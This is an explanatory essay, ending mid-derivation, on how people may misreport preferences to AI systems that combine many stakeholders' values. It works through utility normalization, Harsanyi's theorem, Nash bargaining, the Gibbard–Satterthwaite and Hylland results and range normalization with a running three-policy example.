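# Strategic misreporting of preferences to AI systems that combine many people's values

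## Setting out what is reported and what counts as misreporting

Strategic misreporting of preferences means giving a decision procedure a false account of what one wants in order to get a result one likes better. In an election, for example, a voter whose favourite has no chance may vote for the less disliked of the two front-runners, so the ballot no longer shows what the voter wants. Economists and voting theorists have studied this behaviour for decades. It matters for AI because a single system often serves many people who disagree about how it should behave, so its developers have to combine the preferences those people report.

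Developers of large language models already combine many people's preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they show people pairs of outputs, ask which is better, and train the model on the answers. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that when those people really disagree, fitting one score to all their answers also settles the disagreement, even if nobody chose a method for settling it.

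In the general setting, an AI system must choose one option on behalf of several stakeholders, who are the people, groups or agents whose preferences it takes into account. Only the stakeholders know those preferences, so the system relies on their reports. It uses an aggregation rule, which is a procedure for turning all the reports into one decision, policy or model. If the rule responds to reports at all, the report that brings a stakeholder the best result may not be the true one.

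### Utility functions and their units

A utility function assigns each option a number so that the numbers reproduce a person's preferences, including preferences between gambles. To build one, we assign 0 to the person's worst option and 1 to the best. If the person finds a middle option exactly as good as a gamble with a 60% chance of the best option and a 40% chance of the worst, the middle option has utility 0.6. This method works for anyone whose choices meet certain consistency conditions, which Nash (1950) lists in *The Bargaining Problem*. Among other things, the person can compare any two prospects, ranks them transitively, and will accept one of two equally good prospects in place of the other inside a gamble.

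The same small example will serve throughout. Three stakeholders, S1, S2 and S3, have these utilities for three policies that an AI system could follow:

| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| S2 | 0 | 0.7 | 1 |
| S3 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 1.8 | 2.3 | 1.0 |

If everyone reports truthfully and the system adds up the numbers, B wins. S1 and S2 want opposite things, and both find B tolerable. S1's value of 0.6 for B gives more information than a ranking, because it implies that S1 would choose B over a coin toss between A and C, which is worth 0.5. If S1 valued B at 0.4, S1 would still rank A first, B second and C last, but would prefer the coin toss to B.

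The zero and the unit of these numbers are arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. If $u$ represents someone's preferences, so does $au + b$ for any positive $a$ and any $b$. S1's preferences can be written as (1, 0.6, 0), (10, 6, 0) or (105, 65, 5). One person's choices don't show how their unit compares with anyone else's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* likens assuming that Alice's 10 equals Bob's 10 to assuming that an A in differential equations equals an A in basket weaving.

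Totals depend heavily on the unit. Rescaling S1's row to (10, 6, 0) and leaving the other two rows unchanged makes A win with 10.8 against 7.7 for B. Multiplying S2's row by ten instead makes C win, 10 to 8.6. Neither change alters anyone's preferences. (Adding a constant to someone's row doesn't affect which option wins, because it raises every option's total equally.) The system therefore needs a normalization, a rule for fixing the unit and zero of each utility function, before it can add them.

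### Why add at all

The best-known argument for adding comes from Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, gives a precise statement of the theorem, which has three premises:

- Each individual's ranking of gambles obeys expected utility theory.
- The overall ranking, the one the group or the system acts on, obeys it too.
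- If every individual finds one gamble at least as good as another, so does the overall ranking, and if someone also finds it strictly better, the overall ranking puts it strictly higher. This is a Pareto condition.

It follows that some set of positive weights makes the overall ranking a weighted sum of the individual utilities:

$$W(x) = w_1u_1(x) + w_2u_2(x) + \dots + w_nu_n(x)$$

We can describe any option or gamble by the list of utilities it gives the stakeholders, so that B is (0.6, 0.7, 1). Every stakeholder is indifferent between two gambles with the same list, so by the Pareto condition the group is too. The group's utility therefore depends only on the list. If we mix two gambles half and half, expected utility theory implies that each stakeholder's utility for the mixture is midway between their utilities for the two gambles, and the same is true of the group's utility. Other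 proportions work the same way. A function with this property is a weighted sum of the utilities in the list, plus a constant that affects no choice. The Pareto condition then lets us take the weights to be positive.

Under Harsanyi's theorem, a designer adds people's weighted utilities, but the theorem does not determine the weights or, equivalently, the scale of each person's utilities. In the example, weights of (10, 1, 1) select A and weights of (1, 10, 1) select C, and both satisfy every premise. Multiplying someone's weight by ten has the same effect as multiplying their utilities by ten, which is why Greaves can write the result as a plain sum over suitably chosen scales.

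Philosophers disagree about how much Harsanyi's result establishes. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) recall that his theorems were first acclaimed as pathbreaking contributions to social ethics, and that the economist Amartya Sen later judged them hardly relevant to it. Sen and John Weymark argued that utilities derived from gambles may not measure how well off people are, in which case their sum is not total well-being and the theorem does not vindicate utilitarianism. Greaves replies that "well-being" had no single quantitative meaning before decision theory, so Harsanyi was free to give it one. A designer who only wants to respect preferences probably doesn't need to resolve this dispute.

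Objections to the premises themselves are harder to avoid. Someone who thinks people deserve a fair chance may prefer a coin toss between two equally good outcomes to either outcome for certain, but a group with that preference would violate expected utility theory. Greaves also reports an objection from Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont that people are the final authority on their own tastes but not on facts. A group might unanimously favour a policy because each member holds a different mistaken belief about what it would do, and the Pareto condition would still require the system to follow them.

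### Three ways to fix the scale

Range normalization sets each stakeholder's worst option to 0 and best option to 1:

$$\hat{u}_i(x) = \frac{u_i(x) - \min u_i}{\max u_i - \min u_i}$$

The table above is already in this form. Whatever units S1 starts with, the formula returns (1, 0.6, 0).

Variance normalization gives every stakeholder's utilities the same spread around their average. With $\mu_i$ for the mean of the stakeholder's utilities across the options and $\sigma_i$ for their standard deviation,

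$$\hat{u}_i(x) = \frac{u_i(x) - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Each function then has variance 1. If we weight the three policies equally, the totals in the example become 0.25 for A, 1.41 for B and −1.65 for C, so B wins again. But equal weighting is an extra assumption. The mean and variance, and therefore the scale, depend on how we weight the options, and we could instead weight them by, for example, the probability that each one comes up.

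*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (2020), which favours variance normalization, addresses two questions that also arise for range normalization. The first is how to treat a stakeholder who is indifferent among all the options, since normalizing that person's function would mean dividing by zero. The paper leaves the function unchanged, which is harmless because it adds the same amount to every option's total. The second is whether to rescale separately within each decision or once across all the decisions the system may face. Rescaling within each decision is easier, but it gives a person with little at stake as much influence as a person with a great deal to lose. It can also produce cycles, in which the system chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A in successive decisions. The paper prefers the single scale but concedes that it is much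 harder to apply, because one has to know roughly where an option lies among all possible options.

*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* allows several interpretations of a common scale. Perhaps people's strongest preferences are equally strong. Perhaps they differ, and fairness still requires scaling down the preferences of a person who has enormously strong ones. Or perhaps there is no fact of the matter, and the scale is a device for reaching an equitable agreement. On this last interpretation, social welfare, the sum or average of the stakeholders' true utilities on the common scale, has no meaning until somebody has picked the scale. Two designers who picked different scales could then disagree about the damage from the same lie without either being mistaken.

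The Nash bargaining solution does without a common unit. It starts from a disagreement point $d$, which is what each party gets if no agreement is reached, and picks the outcome with the largest product of gains over that point:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \prod_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(u_i(x) - d_i\bigr)$$

where every party must do at least as well as at $d$. Multiplying one stakeholder's utilities by ten multiplies every product by ten and leaves the winner alone, and subtracting $d_i$ cancels the arbitrary zero. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, calls this property scale invariance. Suppose that failing to agree leaves each of the three stakeholders with 0. Then A scores 1 × 0 × 0.8 = 0, C also scores 0, and B scores 0.6 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.42. Gambles count as outcomes too, but none beats B here. A coin toss between A and C, for instance, scores 0.5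 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1.

Maximizing a product is partly a break with Harsanyi. In any single problem, maximizing some weighted sum also gives the Nash outcome. Here the weights are 1/0.6, 1/0.7 and 1, one over each party's gain at B. But those weights are derived from the solution and shift when the options or the disagreement point change, so no fixed set of weights reproduces the rule across problems. Nash also assumed that each bargainer fully knows the other's preferences, whereas the system lacks full information about the parties' preferences.

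### What a misreport is

A stakeholder misreports when they report something other than their true preferences in order to change the outcome. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give a simple case. Evaluators rate a chatbot's response from 0 to 10, and the system takes the average. One evaluator thinks the response deserves a 3 and expects the two others to give it a 6 each. Reporting 0 instead of 3 lowers the average from 5 to 4, which is closer to the evaluator's true rating.

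The definition assumes that reports are normalized. If the rule adds up raw numbers, S1 can win by reporting (10, 6, 0) without lying, because those numbers accurately represent S1's preferences. Once the system rescales every report, S1 can change the result only by reporting something false, such as the wrong position for B between A and C.

The definition also doesn't assume selfishness. Utilities can include concern for other people, so a stakeholder who gives B a high score out of sympathy for S2 is reporting truthfully. A party that actually changes its preferences because the new ones would carry more weight is also reporting truthfully. That change can distort the outcome as badly as a lie, but it can't be detected by comparing reports with preferences.

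What people report can also differ from what a designer would like to know for several reasons other than misreporting, most commonly error. A tired labeler (a person whose comparisons are used in RLHF) might click the wrong button or misread the prompt. Errors have no purpose, so they tend to scatter and partly cancel as more people answer, whereas misreports lean towards what the reporter wants. Standard RLHF does not distinguish between the two. As Halpern and colleagues describe it, the usual methods treat annotators as interchangeable and conflicting answers as noisy observations of one common truth. These methods therefore treat both lies and honest minority views as noise.

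Some people have no settled opinion to report. Conitzer and colleagues cite work on kidney allocation in which people became indecisive when their answers would have moral consequences, and they ask whether "true" values correspond to anything real in such cases. If a person has no true values on a question, their answer cannot be a misreport, even if it is weak evidence.

Sabotage is also different from misreporting. A saboteur, such as a competitor who floods a feedback form with random ratings, wants to spoil the system and does not care which policy wins. A designer can remove the reason to misreport by choosing a rule under which lying gains nothing, but this would not stop a saboteur. Defence against sabotage is mostly a matter of security and of who gets to take part. Spite is harder to classify. Someone who sincerely wants the reverse of whatever the others want can say so honestly,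 and then no change will ever count as a Pareto improvement. The designer has to decide whether to admit such a person as a stakeholder, because the mathematics does not determine the answer.

### Standards for truthful reporting

A rule is strategyproof if no one can ever gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Let $f$ be the aggregation rule, $u_i$ the stakeholder's true utility function, $r_i$ any other report the stakeholder might send, and $r_{-i}$ the reports of everyone else. Strategyproofness requires

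$$u_i\bigl(f(u_i, r_{-i})\bigr) \ \ge\ u_i\bigl(f(r_i, r_{-i})\bigr) \quad \text{for every } i,\ r_i \text{ and } r_{-i}$$

Economists also call this dominant-strategy incentive compatibility. In the chatbot example, replacing the average with the median achieves it. The median of 3, 6 and 6 is 6, and it stays at 6 if the first evaluator reports 0 instead of 3. For this to hold, Conitzer and colleagues require each evaluator to care only about bringing the median closer to his or her own rating.

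*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) assumes that each labeler chooses which preferences to act out before seeing any comparisons. Its definition of misreporting therefore does not cover a labeler who looks at the actual pairs and then flips selected answers.

Strategyproofness is a strong requirement, and impossibility theorems show that most voting rules anyone would want to use cannot meet it. Three weaker standards relax different parts of the formula.

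Under the Nash standard, truth has to be a best reply when the others are truthful. Suppose five people vote, the option with the most votes wins, and a coin toss breaks ties. Four of them like A best, and the fifth has S2's preferences: C is worth 1, B 0.7 and A nothing. If the four vote honestly, A wins whatever the fifth does, so the fifth loses nothing by voting honestly. But if two of the four vote for B, an honest vote for C leaves A and B tied, which is worth 0.35 on average to the fifth voter, while a vote for B secures 0.7, so truth is no longer a best reply.

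Suppose a rule asks people only for their own preferences, and honest reporting is each person's best reply to honest reporting by the others, whatever group of people takes part. The rule is then strategyproof, because any reports the others could send are the honest reports of some possible group. The Nash standard is therefore weaker than strategyproofness only when the designer applies it just to particular preferences, or uses a procedure that asks people for more than their own preferences, such as what they know about each other.

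The Bayesian standard requires truthful reporting to be the best choice on average, given the stakeholder's beliefs about what the others will report. Suppose the same voter, now in a larger election, thinks there is a 40% chance that A and B will tie for first place without this vote, and a 10% chance that A and C will. Voting for B then gains 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14 on average, against 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 for an honest vote for C. If the two probabilities were swapped, the honest vote would gain more, 0.2 against 0.035. Only the voter's beliefs differ between the two cases, so a Bayesian guarantee is only as reliable as the designer's knowledge of what people believe.

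The remaining standard is ε-strategyproofness, which a rule satisfies if no misreport improves the stakeholder's result by more than some small amount ε. For example, if a rule averages scores from 0 to 10 given by $k$ evaluators, one evaluator can move the result by at most $10/k$, which is 0.01 when there are a thousand evaluators. Schummer (1999) starts from the premise that people with little to gain from manipulating will not bother, and prefers this approach to the Nash and Bayesian ones because those assume so much about what the players know.

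That premise is plausible for a paid labeler on a dull task. It is less plausible for an organized group, because the bound applies to one person at a time. If 300 of the thousand evaluators each report 0 instead of an honest 3, each moves the average by only 0.003, but together they move it by 0.9. The size of ε also can't be interpreted until the utilities have a scale. After range normalization, an ε of 0.01 is one hundredth of the distance between a person's worst and best options.

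*Strategy-Proofness in the Large*, by Azevedo and Budish, defines a condition under which honesty must be nearly optimal in a large enough group when the other reports are drawn independently from any probability distribution that gives every possible report some chance of occurring. This condition is weaker than ε-strategyproofness, which must hold for every combination of reports, but stronger than an approximate Bayesian guarantee, which must hold for only one distribution.

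### What to write down first

Which of these standards a system can meet depends on facts about its setting. A designer should have answers on paper to the following before choosing a rule:

- What are the options? For a language model they might be single responses to a prompt, probability distributions over responses, or whole policies for a type of question. Near-duplicates need a decision too, because under some rules splitting one option into two changes the winner.
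- Who reports? It may be all the stakeholders, a representative sample, or delegates, with someone speaking for small children and others who cannot answer for themselves. If people can open several accounts, one person can count many times over without misstating a single preference.
- What form do reports take? Comparisons, rankings, numerical ratings and free text differ in what they reveal and in what a person can exaggerate. Conitzer and colleagues want a format that is natural to give, informative about preferences, and usable for training.
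- What do reporters know about the rule and about each other? Ignorance can weaken the incentive to manipulate, but Conitzer and colleagues liken relying on it to computer security through obscurity.
- Can money change hands? That is, may the system pay people or charge them according to what they report?

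## Checking whether truthful reporting can be guaranteed

Of the standards above, only strategyproofness protects a system whatever its users believe about one another, so a designer would naturally try for it first. Simple rules fail to meet it. Suppose S1, S2 and S3 each name one policy, the policy with the most votes wins, and ties go to the alphabetically first. If all three vote honestly, S1 names A, S2 names C and S3 names B, so A wins on the tie-break and S2 gets nothing. If S2 names B instead, B wins by two votes to one and S2 gets 0.7. In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that almost no rule, however sophisticated, can prevent users from gaining by misreporting.

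### The theorem for rankings

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem concerns rules that turn people's rankings into a single winning option, under three conditions:

- The rule makes no use of chance, so the same rankings always produce the same winner.
- At least three options can win. Having three on the ballot is not enough: each must win under some combination of reports.
- People may have, and may report, any ranking of the options.

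Every strategyproof rule that meets these conditions is a dictatorship, meaning that one particular person always gets their favourite among the options that can win, whatever the others report. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, notes that the theorem holds whether or not ballots allow ties.

The theorem fails with only two options because majority voting is then strategyproof, since a vote against your own preference can only help the option you like less. A proof for three options and two stakeholders, S1 and S2, starts with a strategyproof rule under which A, B and C can all win. For a fixed report from S1, S2's menu is the set of options that S2 can make win by choosing what to report.

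1. S2 always gets the best option on the menu. If an honest report led to something worse, S2 would gain by sending the report that leads to the best one.
2. S1's favourite is always on S2's menu. Say it is A. Some pair of reports makes A win. When S2 sends the report from that pair, S1 is able to get A, so S1's honest report must produce A too.
3. The menu depends only on S1's favourite. Suppose two rankings with A on top gave S2 different menus, and only one menu contained B. Let S2 rank B first and A second. Then B wins under one of S1's rankings and A under the other, and S1, who likes A best, would gain by switching.
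4. The menu contains either S1's favourite alone or all three options. Suppose it contained A and B but not C. If S1's true ranking is A, C, B and S2's is C, B, A, then B wins. But if S1 claimed to like C best, C would be on the menu by step 2, S2 would get it, and S1 would have exchanged B for C.
5. The menu is equally wide for all of S1's possible favourites. Suppose it contained only A when S1 likes A best, but everything when S1 likes B best. If S1's true ranking is B, A, C and S2 likes C best, then C wins. S1 would do better to claim A as a favourite and get A.

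So either S2 never has a choice and S1 is the dictator, or S2 always has a free choice and is the dictator. For larger groups, one can treat two people as a single voter and build up from smaller groups.

Step 4 requires someone who ranks A first, C second and B last. Nobody in the running example has that ranking, since all three stakeholders put B first or second. If a designer knew in advance that everyone would see B as between A and C, the proof would fail at this step, and choosing the median favourite would be strategyproof.

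### Asking for more than a ranking

Asking people for ratings instead of rankings would capture how strongly they feel, but it would not help guarantee truthful reports. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved the result for game forms, which are any procedures whose outcome depends on what people do. People might rate options, approve them, spend points on them or answer interview questions. As Vlek states the result in *Allan Gibbard*, if a game form has at least three possible outcomes and everyone always has a dominant strategy (an action at least as good as any other, whatever the rest do), then it is dictatorial, meaning that one player can secure any of the possible outcomes by choosing the right action.

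Ehlers, Majumdar and colleagues (2016) point out in *Continuity and Incentive Compatibility in Cardinal Voting Mechanisms* that a strategyproof rating rule without chance can't respond to strength of preference at all. Suppose that, with the other reports fixed, B wins when S1 reports (1, 0.6, 0) and A wins when S1 reports (1, 0.4, 0). S1 prefers A in both cases, so if S1's true rating of B is 0.6, S1 will report 0.4 to make A win. To be strategyproof, the rule must therefore treat both reports alike, which means it can use only the rankings.

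Software that asked people for their true preferences and then cast the best strategic vote for each of them would not guarantee truthful reporting either. The interview and the software together make up another game form, so the theorem applies to it too.

### Letting chance decide

When the outcome depends on chance, people compare lotteries, and a ranking of the policies does not determine which lottery someone prefers. Suppose the voting rule from the start of this section breaks ties at random. Honest votes give each policy a one-third chance, which S1 values at (1 + 0.6 + 0)/3 = 0.53. Voting for B makes B certain, which S1 values at 0.6, so S1 gains by lying. If S1 valued B at only 0.4, the ranking would be the same, but S1 would value the honest vote at 0.47 and the lie at 0.4.

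Gibbard's 1977 paper calls a rule manipulable if lying would raise a person's expected utility under even one utility function that fits their true ranking. It covers rules that use rankings without ties to assign each option a probability of winning. Every strategyproof rule of this kind is a probability mixture of rules that are each either unilateral, meaning that only one person's ballot has any effect, or duple, meaning that only two options, fixed in advance, can win. For example, drawing one ballot at random and carrying out its first choice is a mixture of unilateral rules, while drawing two options at random and holding a majority vote between them is a mixture of duple rules.

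Gibbard offers both as unattractive examples, but the random pair does rather well in the running example. B beats both A and C by two votes to one, and A beats C by the same margin, so B wins with probability 2/3 and A with probability 1/3. The expected total utility is 2.13, or 93% of the 2.3 that B would give for certain. But even if everyone liked B best, the vote would be between A and C a third of the time, and B would lose. With $m$ options, a unanimous favourite gets into the drawn pair with probability only $2/m$, which is 2% if the options are a hundred candidate responses from a language model.

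Suppose there are at least three options, and the designer requires that an option have no chance of being chosen when everyone prefers some other option to it. By Gibbard's theorem, the only method that guarantees truthful reporting is then random dictatorship, which draws one stakeholder, with probabilities fixed beforehand, and carries out that person's favourite. If the designer also requires the lottery itself to be efficient, meaning that no other lottery is better for everyone, only ordinary dictatorship remains.

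A year later, Gibbard (1978) extended the result to ratings in *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes*, which covers procedures that give each person finitely many possible actions, such as whole-number scores from 0 to 10. If everyone has a dominant strategy whatever their utilities, the procedure again amounts to a mixture of unilateral and duple schemes.

### Hylland's theorem

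Scores from a finite list still can't express every utility function. The economist Aanund Hylland removed that restriction in his unpublished 1980 paper *Strategy proofness of voting procedures with lotteries as outcomes*. *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes* (Dutta, Peters and Sen, 2005) gives a simpler proof of his result and states the exact conditions. The number of options is finite and at least three. Each person reports a full utility function, with 1 for the best option and 0 for the worst, and can report any such function that has a single best option. People compare lotteries by expected utility. The rule must also satisfy unanimity, which requires only that an option everyone likes best wins for certain.

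Under these conditions a rule is strategyproof if and only if it is a random dictatorship. There are fixed weights $\beta_i$, non-negative and adding up to 1, such that

$$\Pr(x) = \sum_{i\,:\,x \text{ is } i\text{'s favourite}} \beta_i$$

The rule collects complete utility functions and then ignores everything in them except the top option.

The proof's central argument is that the rule can't give compromises any probability. Suppose one person likes A best, another likes C best, and both find B almost as good as their favourite. Let $p_A$, $p_B$ and $p_C$ be the probabilities the rule assigns.

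Dutta and colleagues first consider two people, one who likes X best and another who likes Y best with X a very close second. The second person could name X as their favourite and, by unanimity, get it for certain. Reporting honestly must be about as good for them, so nearly all the probability must fall on X and Y. Similar comparisons show that the first person's favourite gets probability $\lambda$ and the second person's gets $1-\lambda$, whichever options X and Y are.

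Now replace the first person with someone who likes B best, A almost as much, and C not at all. An honest report gives this newcomer B with probability $\lambda$ and C otherwise. By imitating the person they replaced, the newcomer would get A or B with probability $p_A + p_B$. Honesty is therefore safe only if $\lambda \ge p_A + p_B$. Replacing the second person in the same way, with someone who likes B best, C almost as much, and A not at all, gives $1-\lambda \ge p_B + p_C$. Adding these,

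$$1 \ \ge\ p_A + 2p_B + p_C \ =\ 1 + p_B$$

so $p_B = 0$. (Strictly, this holds in the limit, as the gap between first and second choices shrinks to nothing.) Under a strategyproof rule, raising one's value for an option never lowers its probability. If B gets nothing when both people find it nearly perfect, it gets nothing when they like it less.

Brandl (2015), in *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences*, reports that when people can have several equally good favourites, the only reasonable strategyproof rules are weak random dictatorships. Under these rules, the person drawn is sure to get one of their favourites, but other people's reports may decide which. *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences under Conditional Expected Utility* (2026) extends the random dictatorship result to rules that use a lottery to choose a set of options, such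 as a shortlist, instead of a single option. For the preferences it considers, again only random dictatorships satisfy both unanimity and strategyproofness.

### What random dictatorship costs

With equal weights, random dictatorship in the running example gives A, B and C a one-third chance each:

| | B for certain | Random dictatorship |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | 0.6 | 0.53 |
| S2 | 0.7 | 0.57 |
| S3 | 1 | 0.6 |
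| Total | 2.3 | 1.7 |

The expected total is about 74% of the best available. All three stakeholders would rather have B for certain than the draw, but switching to B in such cases would give people a reason to lie. Unequal weights would help only by luck, because the designer has to fix them before seeing the reports. Giving S3 all the weight would yield a total of 2.3, while giving it all to S2 would yield 1.0.

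The loss can be far larger. Dutta and colleagues imagine 1,000 people choosing among 1,001 options, where everyone has a different favourite but the same second choice. Random dictatorship never selects that second choice. If each person values their favourite at 1, the second choice at 0.99 and everything else at 0, the second choice would give a total value of 990, while random dictatorship gives 1.

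Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, prove a similar result for AI systems whose users' utilities are linear in a fixed set of features. In the worst case, random dictatorship secures an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible social welfare. (For RLHF, *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives a bound of 1/k for k labelers.) The bad cases in Wojtowicz and colleagues' proof involve a person or small group with a very strong preference, opposed by a large majority that cares only slightly. When they fitted utilities to real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model responses, they found no such extreme conflicts, and random dictatorship lost only a limited part of the attainable welfare. A designer with data on how preferences vary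 can check how close a system comes to the worst case.

### Strategyproof rules without unanimity

Wojtowicz and colleagues also note that nobody has explicitly described all strategyproof rules for people who maximize expected utility, even when the outcomes are lotteries over finitely many options. Hylland's theorem covers only unanimous rules, and many other rules are strategyproof. In *Strategy-proof probabilistic rules for expected utility maximizers*, van der Stel, Bogomolnaia and Barberà build a large class of them by mixing two kinds of rule. One kind, called unilateral, lets one person choose from a fixed set of lotteries. The other shifts weight between two fixed lotteries according to who prefers which. The three also prove that any strategyproof rule whose probabilities are twice continuously differentiable in the reports is a mixture of unilateral rules.

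Some of these rules do get people to reveal how strongly they feel. In an example from Ehlers and colleagues, one person reports a value $\theta$ for their middle option, and the rule sets these probabilities:

$$\text{best: } \tfrac12 - \tfrac{\theta^2}{4} \qquad \text{middle: } \tfrac{\theta}{2} \qquad \text{worst: } \tfrac12 - \tfrac{\theta}{2} + \tfrac{\theta^2}{4}$$

If S1 honestly reports 0.6, A has a 41% chance of being chosen, B 30% and C 29%, which S1 values at 0.59. Reporting 0.9 would lower that value to 0.57, and reporting 0.1 would lower it to 0.53. Honesty is best for S1, but S1's worst option is still chosen 29% of the time, even though no one else's preferences conflict with S1's. The missing catalogue therefore probably matters less to a designer than it sounds, because under Hylland's other conditions, any rule in it that isn't a random dictatorship will sometimes risk passing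 over an option that everyone likes best.

Requiring continuity restricts strategyproof rules further. Ehlers and colleagues work with utilities that have not been rescaled, and ask that small changes in a report that preserve its ranking produce only small changes in the lottery. A strategyproof rule that meets this condition must ignore the zero and unit of each person's utilities. If the rule is also uniformly continuous, so that one standard of "small" works for all reports, it must ignore everything except the ranking. For example, dividing (1, 0.6, 0) and (1, 0.4, 0) by a thousand gives almost identical reports, so the rule must give them almost the same lottery. Because the rule ignores units, the original reports get those same lotteries. Dividing by ever larger numbers shows that the two lotteries must be identical.

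*Ordinality in Random Allocation* (2025) calls this uniform condition strong, and the condition has less force for a system that rescales reports. After range normalization, no utility function is close to zero everywhere. The 41–30–29 rule still uses S1's value for B, and it varies smoothly with that value.

Hylland's theorem has another limitation, since its proof needs people whose second choice is almost as good as their first. Dutta and colleagues suppose instead that utilities come in steps of size $\eta$. For two people and three options, they construct a unanimous, strategyproof rule that can choose a compromise when the two favourites differ and both people value the compromise at 0.5 or more. The compromise's probability is at most $\eta/(1+\eta)$, which is 20% for steps of a quarter but under 1% for steps of a hundredth. They prove that such rules approach random dictatorship as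 the steps shrink. The steps have to be in people's actual preferences. If only the form is coarse, for example because it has five boxes, this exception doesn't arise and Gibbard's 1978 theorem applies.

### Which assumptions a designer can drop

In all of these theorems, a rule is manipulable if someone can gain by lying in even one possible situation, however rare the situation or small the gain. Under the voting rule with alphabetical ties, three people can rank three options in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations. Someone gains by lying in 36 of them, though one would be enough to make the rule manipulable. In those 36 cases, the three voters have different favourites, so A wins on the tie-break, and at least one of the two voters who prefer another option ranks A last.

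They also don't show whether people will find the lie, which requires S2 to realize that A is about to win and that S3 will vote for B. A lie that benefits the liar doesn't necessarily hurt the group. For example, when S2 votes for B, total utility rises from 1.8 to 2.3. Simulations and experiments could measure how often people can gain by lying, how much they gain and how many of them notice the chance.

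A designer who wants more than random dictatorship can offer has to give up one of the assumptions behind these results. The main candidates are:

- Unrestricted preferences. Medians work when everyone's preferences follow a common order, and Wojtowicz and colleagues find that linear utilities also allow more strategyproof rules than random dictatorship. The designer needs evidence that people's preferences really have the assumed shape, since the guarantee doesn't cover anyone whose preferences lack it.
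- No payments. If people can pay, the system can charge them for the effect of their reports on everyone else. This requires that they can trade money against the options, and that the designer is willing to let money enter the decision.
- One decision at a time. If the same people face many decisions, the system can use quotas to limit how often each person claims a strong preference, so that exaggerating today costs influence tomorrow. The decisions have to be similar enough for such a limit to make sense.
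- Exact truthfulness. A designer can settle for small gains from lying, or for honesty that is best on average. *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice* counts a lie as successful only if it pays under every utility function that fits the liar's ranking, and this admits more attractive rules. S1's vote for B under the lottery tie-break wouldn't count, because it pays only if B is worth more than 0.5. Relaxing the standard doesn't rescue every rule, though: Ehlers and colleagues show that, under mild conditions on people's beliefs, choosing the option with the highest sum of raw utilities fails even the Bayesian standard.

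## Choosing a scale: range normalization and exaggeration

A designer who gives up exact truthfulness can go back to adding utilities, but has to know which lies benefit the people who tell them on the chosen scale. Range normalization is the simplest scale to start with, because it needs only each person's own worst and best options. Economists call the rule that adds up utilities on this scale relative utilitarianism.

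### The case for putting everyone between 0 and 1

Harsanyi's theorem leaves the weights open. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, fixed them by taking the conditions from Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem on combining rankings, weakening them, and applying them to preferences over gambles. Relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies the weakened set. Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, reach the same rule by a shorter route. They begin with Harsanyi's weighted sum, written in 0-to-1 utilities, whose weights may still change whenever anyone's preferences change. Three further axioms pin them down:

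- Separability: how much S1 counts relative to S2 depends only on the preferences of those two. Each person's weight can then depend only on that person's own preferences.
- Invariance: some options are redundant, because everyone finds them exactly as good as some gamble over the remaining options. If people change their minds about which gamble that is, the weights stay the same. Together with separability, this makes each weight a constant.
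- Anonymity: the rule treats everyone alike, so the constants are equal.

The proof requires at least three people and more than six times as many options as people, so it doesn't cover three stakeholders choosing among three policies. A designer may also object to the axioms on moral grounds. Separability forbids giving someone extra weight because they are badly outnumbered, and the axioms together forbid discounting preferences that the designer considers bad taste. Börgers and Choo present the axioms as a description of what a planner's choices would reveal, not as moral requirements.

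Pivato (2007), in *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution*, gives an argument from self-interest. Imagine people who must agree on one rule for a long series of future disputes, without knowing which side they will be on in any of them. For a certain class of random disputes, relative utilitarianism gives them the highest expected utility of all rules that ignore the units of people's utilities. (Pivato's version sets the status quo to 0 instead of the worst option.)

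### Lying about the middle

Range normalization still leaves people free to misplace their middle options. In the running example, honest totals give B 2.3 against 1.8 for A. Suppose S1 reports $b$ for B instead of the true 0.6. A's total stays at 1.8 and B's becomes $b + 1.7$, so A wins if $b$ is below 0.1. S1 then gets 1 instead of 0.6, a gain of 0.4. S2 loses 0.7 and S3 loses 0.2, so social welfare falls by 0.5. (Variance normalization also allows S1 to make A win, but only by ranking B below C.)

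To find this lie, S1 has to know roughly what the others will report. A person in a large group usually doesn't, and for such a person a simple model of influence gives the best report. Let $r_x$ be the score that S1 reports for option $x$, and $\bar r$ the average of S1's reported scores. Assume that reporting a higher score for an option slightly raises its chance of winning:

$$\Pr(x) = p_x + \varepsilon\,(r_x - \bar r)$$

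Here $p_x$ is the chance that $x$ would have if S1 scored every option the same, and $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. Subtracting $\bar r$ keeps the probabilities adding up to 1. Writing $\bar u$ for the average of S1's true utilities, S1's expected utility is

$$\sum_x p_x u_x \;+\; \varepsilon \sum_x r_x\,(u_x - \bar u)$$

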